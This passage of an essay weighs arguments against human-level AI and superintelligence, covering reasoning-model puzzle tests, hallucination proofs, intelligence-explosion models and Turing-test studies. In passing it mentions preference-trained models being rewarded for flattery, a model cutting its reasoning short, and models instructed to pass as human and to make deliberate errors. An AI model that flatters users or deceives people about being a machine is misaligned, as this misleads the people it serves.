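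Sikka and Sikka doubt that written steps solve the problem. They say that each step has the same limit, and that one step of a task may need more computation than it allows. But a model can break a large step into smaller ones, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this is enough for every problem in P. Sikka and Sikka also say that models cannot write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is a real practical limit, but developers can raise it, and a model that can run programs often does not need to write the steps itself.

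### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how much difference a program can make. It has three pegs and a stack of discs on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one.

To move *n* discs, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, and finally moves the other *n* − 1 discs on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, the next values are 3, 7 and 15, and in general M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. A person making one move a second would need about 12 days without a break, but this short Python program prints every move:

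```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("Move disc", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(20, "A", "B", "C")
```

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle and three others to test language models at Apple. They wanted to find out how well "reasoning models", which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, cope as problems get harder. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without such reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. For some experiments they also used OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek, and a simulator checked every move. They found that:

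- On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On harder puzzles, reasoning models did better.
- Above a certain size, every model failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.
- Near that size, reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.
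- Giving a model the solution algorithm did not help. It still failed at about the same size.

Sikka and Sikka cite these results in support of their argument, but a limit on computation does not explain them well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle appears less often on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

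### Replies to *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens a move, a list of moves for 13 discs takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Lawsen also cited a test in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. When he asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, rather than list the moves, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He acknowledged running too few trials for a reliable statistical result.

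Lawsen also found a mistake in the river puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a shared boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing these impossible cases.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but maintained that the main result still held. Eight discs take 255 moves, or only about 2,500 tokens, and models typically made their first mistake after about 40 moves. Models also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs. To rule out randomness in the choice of tokens as the main cause of the failures, the team ran DeepSeek-R1 without it. The model still failed at eight discs, whereas it solved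 18.2% of those puzzles with randomness.

A replication supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer would be too long. It still struggled at about eight discs. Two copies working together did worse and often moved discs back and forth without progress. However, Gemini reliably solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

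Together, these results show that some 2025 models made mistakes in long calculations even when they had enough room. Small error rates add up over many tokens. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999 has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that engineers can correct these errors. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which received only the information needed for that move. They discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, and repeated the question until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

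*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

For example, if *p* is 0.99 and *k* is 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million times. The chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly is then about 99%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The formula assumes that errors are independent. In the experiment, the system used relatively small models and completed more than a million steps without an error. But Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, so they did not show that a model could find such a division itself.

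Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test reasoning, so it made sense to exclude tools, just as a teacher might forbid software in a calculus exam. But there is no reason to exclude programs when asking what a machine can do. People use computers too, and few could recite 255 moves from memory without a mistake.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offered a proof that does not depend on the transformer. They define hallucination as giving an answer that differs from the correct one, and use a diagonal argument like the one about the halting problem. The idea is to list all the models and all the questions, then choose correct answers that the models do not give:

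| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 answers | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 3 answers | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Correct answer | Anything but 4 | Anything but 7 or 5 | Anything but 1, 5 or 8 |

Model 1 is wrong from the first question onwards, Model 2 from the second and Model 3 from the third. If the list continues in the same way, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The correct answers are still computable, because for each question a computer could run the models that must be wrong about it and choose an answer none of them gives.

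The proof applies to any computer program that answers questions, but it does not show that the errors matter. It defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, and people may never ask those questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that errors can be inevitable and still extremely rare, and that such theorems need careful interpretation before anyone draws practical conclusions from them.

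*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves another limit for algorithms in general. A learner sees examples from an unknown "language" (here, any set of strings) and must produce more strings from it. For some collections of possible languages, an opponent can always choose a language and examples that prevent the learner from ever producing a correct string. But no opponent chooses human languages to defeat learners.

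The diagonal proof also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A program that always answers "I don't know" is useless, but it never says anything false. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues used this distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argued that models get some facts wrong because the facts follow no pattern. For example, a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. It could say it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that, so developers who want high scores train models to guess.

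Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

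According to Futurism, the OpenAI researchers accepted that accuracy would never reach 100% but denied that hallucinations are inevitable, because models "can abstain when uncertain". The article added that popular chatbots hardly ever do. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less but still gave wrong answers in confident language. Knowing when to abstain therefore remains a practical problem, but the proof does not show that it is unsolvable.

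### Which limits apply to people?

People cannot answer every question correctly either. Suppose someone is asked to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if she says "yes", it was "no". This is true whether or not her brain works like a computer. Like a machine, she can avoid the mistake by refusing to answer.

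A person also has limited time to think before each word. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers immediately, but they can do it on paper by writing down intermediate results, as a transformer does.

| Limit | Transformer that answers immediately | All computers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot carry out a long enough series of dependent steps | Yes, on standard assumptions | No, given enough time and memory | No, given enough time and paper |
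| Cannot write out an answer that is too long for the time available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has no known fast way to find the shortest route in every case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must get some question wrong if it has to answer all of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An impossibility proof would need a limit that holds for every computer but not for people, and none of these limits meets that requirement. The first holds only for one way of using a transformer, and the others also hold for people.

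## Would human-level machines lead to superintelligence?

Singularity theorists expect human-level machines to lead to superintelligence. A critic can reject this claim and still accept that machines will one day match people, so an argument that machines will never far surpass people doesn't show that they can't match them.

### From Good's argument to three premises

In 1965 Good wrote that a machine better than any human at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in three premises. In them, "AI", "AI+" and "AI++" mean human-level, greater-than-human and superintelligent machines:

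1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes that no defeater, such as a war or a ban, gets in the way. "Soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. This is awkward for Chalmers, because emulation is his main reason for expecting human-level machines. He answers that emulations running on fast hardware or in large groups would help people find an extendible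 method.

The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

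In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every machine in the series to beat its designer by some minimum amount. This answers the formal point but leaves open whether such a series could continue. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, though Awret (2012) reports in his *Introduction* to the symposium that Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

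A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument that shows why the thesis matters. Someone who taught better than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, which would lead to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts this, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the limits of the brain may reduce the gains further. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

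Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only one ability, such as programming, that machines can use to increase that same ability in their successors, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The process could in principle start with a machine well below human level overall. So a proof that no machine can do every task humans can would not rule out an explosion in programming ability, though that explosion might bring little progress in science or politics.

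Bringsjord argued that no ordinary computer can create anything more powerful than a Turing machine. He concluded that a series of machines starting with ordinary AI would never reach superintelligence, so one of the three premises must be false. But as Chalmers pointed out, intelligence can vary enormously within a Turing machine's limits, so a superintelligence need not exceed them.

### Bostrom's formula

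In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines in detail:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

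The result depends on how resistance changes as machines improve. Suppose a machine's intelligence, *I*, starts at 1 and the design effort always equals *I*, because the machine does the designing. The table gives four cases, all starting with growth of 10% a year.

| Resistance | Growth in intelligence | Years to double | Years to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Speeds up, and becomes infinite after 10 years | 5 | 9.9 |
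| Stays constant | Stays at 10% a year | 7 | 46 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Adds the same amount each year | 10 | 990 |
| Rises in proportion to *I*² | Adds less and less each year | 15 | 50,000 |

Bostrom's example of an explosion belongs in the first row. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if people supply a constant effort of 1, the machine adds an effort of *I*, and resistance is 1/*I*. With a suitable constant, the rate of improvement per month is then

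(ln 2/18) × (1 + *I*) × *I*,

and after *t* months 2*I*/(1 + *I*) = 2^(*t*/18). The left side approaches 2 as *I* grows without limit, and the right side reaches 2 when *t* is 18.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail at some point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that it may fail early. He proves that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for each round of improvement falls rapidly toward zero.

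In an older argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, computers double their own speed after every two years of work. Each doubling halves the time the next one takes, so the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if a round can never take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to manufacture new chips, speed eventually doubles once a month. That is still extremely fast growth, but speed is finite at every date.

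### Reasons to expect growth to slow

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they would improve after that. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Rapid growth that continues until machines surpass people as far as people surpass mice is an extraordinary claim, and it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
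3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm became instantaneous, the remaining tenth would still stop it from running more than ten times faster.
4. Resources and physical laws impose limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and making them smaller is increasingly difficult and expensive.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance.

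He adds that rapid growth often does not last. A 1960 model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The second, third and fourth reasons show that growth will eventually slow, but not that it will slow before machines reach superintelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but he thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had stopped close to them. Even if no algorithm is much better than the brain's, speed alone might make up much of the difference. He imagines a machine that achieves in one second as much as the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

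Thorstad and Chalmers also have different speeds in mind. Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers claims only that superintelligence would follow within decades, so his third premise could be true at that speed. Thorstad's objections are more damaging to Bostrom, who thinks the transition will probably take from minutes to a few years.

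Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is stronger. Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He says a small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in results, since Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing shows nothing about later stages, when researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Turing's achievement also suggests that his design ability was far above average. And many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability may not rise together.

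Bostrom gives more specific reasons to expect low resistance to improvement. For example, engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, train a machine on the whole Library of Congress or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

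### Hardware and the measurement of intelligence

Bostrom's historical argument concerns computer hardware. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while designers' effort stayed the same, each unit of effort added more capacity than the last, and resistance fell in proportion to 1/*I*. Thorstad objects that designers' effort did not stay the same, since keeping up the pace of improvement took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that intelligence rose in step with hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

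The correction about effort makes little difference. If capacity doubled every two years, it grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. In 2014, researchers were therefore adding about 3 million times as much capacity each year as in 1971, with 18 times the effort. The effort needed for each unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 160,000, so resistance, as Bostrom defines it, also fell. If capacity were the same thing as intelligence, his model would still predict accelerating growth. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on the other correction, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity.

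Whether human-level machines would lead to superintelligence depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess and Go ratings, for example, use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers anticipated this problem, writing that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He wanted a scale that fits ordinary judgements about who is far more intelligent than whom, but he did not supply one.

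### Machines without a will

Chalmers thought lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and such machines might see that creating successors was not in their own interests.

According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot have motives or a will, because every use of AI depends on human intentions, even when people intend the output to be random. They conclude that the singularity will not happen.

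Human intentions would be enough to drive Good's mechanism. Engineers could tell a machine to design a better one, then tell the new machine to do the same. The process does not require machines to escape human control, although the press release defines the singularity as the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks a machine can pursue a goal without human-like motives. A chess program already searches for checkmate without wanting to win, and a designer could give a more capable system a formula to maximise. Awret reports that most AI researchers, and Chalmers himself, lean towards the view that values are largely independent of intelligence.

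Landgrebe and Smith may be right that machines lack a will, if a "will" means having desires of one's own. To rule out an intelligence explosion, they would also have to show that a system without desires cannot design a better system. Their argument about the will does not establish this limit on what machines can do.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies now use AI to develop AI, so researchers can begin to measure the feedback that Good described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. An OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending shows how much researchers use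 AI, but not how much it speeds up their progress.

A more direct test produced modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the research organisation METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and note that several observers think AI is still finding only the easiest improvements.

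Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the computing power used for training stopped growing. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same level of ability. Progress accelerates by itself if

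*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where:

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when *A* rises by 1%, with AI capabilities held fixed. It is low if good ideas become harder to find.
- *b* is the percentage change in that rate when AI capabilities rise by 1%.
- *c* is the percentage change in AI capabilities when *A* rises by 1%.

If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, the growth rate falls. The four rows of the table for Bostrom's formula correspond to totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1. So Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable, because progress could fizzle out even if machines took over all AI research.

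Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort has produced a roughly equal percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by *e*, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore increase research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The result does not depend on their choice of capability scale, so they avoid the difficulty Chalmers noticed.

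They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% a point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points over roughly this period, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true increase is probably even further below the threshold.

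This estimate is highly uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call it a rough calculation and say they have almost no direct evidence about how research effort responds to better AI. The threshold could also be lower or higher. They list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that number in their formula, with the rest unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9% and would reverse the conclusion. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, researchers are getting less progress for their effort and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit of each point to increase as AI improves.

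Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation, efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other process. Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as optimising code, and have much less effect on the rest of the economy. New algorithms may also need more computing power for experiments and training than companies can obtain. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

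A July 2026 METR note by two of the paper's authors says that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

Researchers inside the AI companies also take the possibility seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote the September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with co-authors including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

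Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Going by the update's title, the group expects the intelligence explosion in 2027.

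## Have machines already done what the arguments rule out?

Language models can now pass for human in short typed conversations. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that no machine would ever master human conversation, and van Rooij and colleagues predicted that careful tests would quickly distinguish AI systems from people. The new results count against parts of both predictions, but none of the tests meets all of the critics' conditions.

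### What the critics predicted

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody had come close to building a machine that could converse like a person. They considered three obstacles insurmountable: no known kind of mathematical model fits dialogue, nobody could ever collect enough examples to cover its variety, and speakers leave much of their meaning unsaid.

They wrote that until someone proposed a suitable kind of model, the idea that proper use of language would emerge from enough storage and processing power would remain "a product of magical thinking". Their claim was about dialogue in general, and they expected programs to be useful in highly restricted conversations. They also said that passing the test Turing described in 1950 would not be a useful sign of AGI, and they said so years before any language model passed such a test.

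In 2022, a University at Buffalo press release contrasted the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book with Elon Musk's 2020 prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. According to the release, the book argued that this would not happen, "not by 2025, not ever". In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith gave two examples of machines that they said nobody could engineer, one to look after young children in a playground and one to answer a heckler with a witty retort.

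Van Rooij and colleagues predicted in 2024 that any system built in the next few decades would almost certainly be nothing like a human mind, or even like one broad ability of that mind. They wrote that the errors of such systems "cannot be contained to be small" and that rigorous, unbiased tests would quickly show that the systems behave differently from people. In a 2026 Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij said that AI systems would not get close to human-level cognition even if companies spent astronomical resources on training them.

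### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as in a similar game in which a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the figures people often associate with the test come from Turing's separate prediction that, by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

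The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that a language model had passed the Turing test. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts, the 284 participants each took part in eight rounds, as a judge or as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge talked to the human and the AI at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes chose the one that seemed human.

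According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*, some participants were students at the University of California, San Diego, and the rest were paid to take part online. Jones and Bergen told some models to adopt a "persona", a human character with its own tone and manner of speaking. The table shows how often judges chose each system as the human.

| System | Chosen as the human |
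|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges who could not tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked Llama 56% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. They picked GPT-4.5 almost three times as often as the real person, which is more often than they would pick a perfect imitation.

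ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Judges usually recognised it as a machine, so they were not simply guessing. But they picked it over a real person as the human in almost a quarter of games, so five minutes of typing is not a very demanding test.

The result also depended heavily on the instructions, since GPT-4.5 passed with a persona but failed without one. In an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions. Judges in that test talked to only one partner at a time and could call every partner human, so GPT-4's score should be compared with the 66% that real people achieved.

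The study later appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its experiments had nearly 500 participants in total and included a separate replication in which some conversations lasted 15 minutes. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* calls it the first study to find that, under Turing's rules, judges took models for humans as often as they did actual humans. Jones said that with the right instructions, models can show the same tone, humour and fallibility as people.

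A machine can reveal that it is a machine by performing too well, so Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A persona gives a model no new knowledge and may make it withhold some of the knowledge it has. The test therefore measures how well a machine resembles a person rather than how well it can do a person's work.

### Other languages, groups and senses

Landgrebe and Smith stress that conversation depends on a shared culture. In a Finnish test, the researchers also predicted, in a statement registered before the experiment, that the local language and culture would expose the machine, but the judges did no better than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in the 36 completed games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Of the 178 verdicts given during the conversations, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided.

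The test was too small to show that the model was indistinguishable from a Finn. Judges who reached a final decision were right 52% of the time, but with only 33 decisions, the uncertainty around that figure runs from about 35% to 68%. Judges who are right two-thirds of the time in the long run could plausibly get this result.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a remark can depend on something said much earlier, so longer conversations should be harder for machines to imitate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested a similar idea by asking participants to tell a human group discussion from one written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The researchers expected participants to do better with longer discussions but found no significant effect of length. When discussions reached 16 posts, participants did little better than chance, perhaps because they lost focus. However, participants could only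 read the discussions, whereas a judge who takes part can return to an earlier remark and ask about it.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three were language tasks (describing pictures, associating words and conversing) and three were vision tasks (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people would look). The 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell human responses from AI responses in a total of 72,191 tests.

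The gap between humans and AI is narrowing, as the study's title indicates. This is hard to reconcile with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that AI will remain "off by light-years" however much it improves, which they apply to perception and language separately as well as to the whole mind. But the gap has not closed, so the study does not show that AI systems are indistinguishable from people on all six tasks.

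### Did these tests meet Landgrebe and Smith's conditions?

Landgrebe and Smith's test of conversation is stricter than Jones and Bergen's in most respects.

| | Landgrebe and Smith | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Speech, with a person the machine can see | Typed messages |
| Length | Unlimited | Five minutes, or up to 15 in the replication |
| Success | The person can pursue her own aims without making a special effort | The judge takes the machine for a human |

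The last row does more than make their test harder, because a chatbot that openly says it is a machine would fail the Turing test but might still help someone achieve her aims. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that people talk to language models every day to get answers, advice and company. In that sense, the models already meet part of Landgrebe and Smith's condition. Rapaport adds that their answers are not trustworthy, so a user who needs a reliable answer must make the extra effort of checking it.

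He also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person talks to the machine without trying to catch it out, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert looks for the weaknesses of such systems. Jones and Bergen's judges were between the two, because they were trying to identify the machine but were not chosen for their expertise. Their accuracy had no consistent relationship with their age, how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. This suggests that ordinary familiarity does not help much, but an expert with a list of known weaknesses might do better. Rapaport therefore thinks a better question is whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges.

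The results weaken Landgrebe and Smith's reasons more than their conclusion. If nobody could collect enough conversations to train a machine, or if machines could never handle unstated meaning, a model should struggle even in a five-minute chat, where people use vague pronouns, jokes and hints. Models handle these well enough to fool judges. The obstacles may return in longer or more demanding conversations, but Landgrebe and Smith would have to show where and why.

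Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, two years before Landgrebe and Smith's paper, and Landgrebe and Smith wrote that recent advances in machine learning had changed nothing. This weakens one reply they could make, that language models are the new kind of mathematical model they had said was missing.

Developers have also found a way around the objection that nobody can define a score for good conversation. People compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer, and a second network learns to predict these preferences. Its predictions serve as the score for training the language model, so developers do not need to define good conversation. The score is imperfect and sometimes rewards flattery.

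### The second edition on language models

Landgrebe and Smith have not withdrawn their conclusion. Routledge, the publisher, says the core argument is unchanged in the 2025 edition. Its chapters include "Why machines will not master human language" and "Why machines will not master social interaction". According to the book's website, one of the main changes is that Landgrebe and Smith apply their arguments to large language models. They also discuss practical intelligence, the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. They argue that AI systems are best seen as pieces of mathematics, which cannot think, feel or will.

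The point about thinking and feeling would not rule out a machine that did everything people do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about novelty is more relevant to performance. In 2024 they wrote that ChatGPT is narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material, though they accepted that the range of topics is very large. General AI, they wrote, would have to deal with new situations. They also argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, cannot find new solutions to problems it has not met before.

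Both systems constantly deal with inputs that are new in the ordinary sense. Most games of Go soon reach a position that nobody has played before. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sequences. Only a tiny fraction make sense, but even those are far too many for any collection of texts to contain. A program that could only repeat stored answers would quickly fail at either task.

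Landgrebe and Smith must therefore mean a deeper kind of novelty, as in a problem that needs a new concept or method. They may be right that this is harder for machines. But to test the claim, someone has to decide which problems are new before seeing whether a machine solves them. Otherwise, a critic can always reply that a solved problem was related to something in the training data, even though most human inventions are also related to what their inventors had learned.

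The heckler and the playground are better tests because anyone can recognise success. A comedian could compare a machine's retorts with those of other comedians without knowing which were the machine's. The playground is harder, since the machine would need a body and parents would need good evidence that it was safe. A machine that did both as well as people would refute two specific predictions, regardless of how it worked.

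### The "decoy" reply

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI systems can be impressive and fool people. They say their theorem predicts this, and they call such systems decoys because a system can look human in an easy test and fail in a careful one. They expect the cycle of claims and refutations to continue, and they write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

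They cite one study in which language models did badly on less common features of language, and another in which neural networks matched some aspects of human speech recognition but failed on others. They also cite a 2023 paper in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparently sudden new abilities often result from how researchers score the answers.

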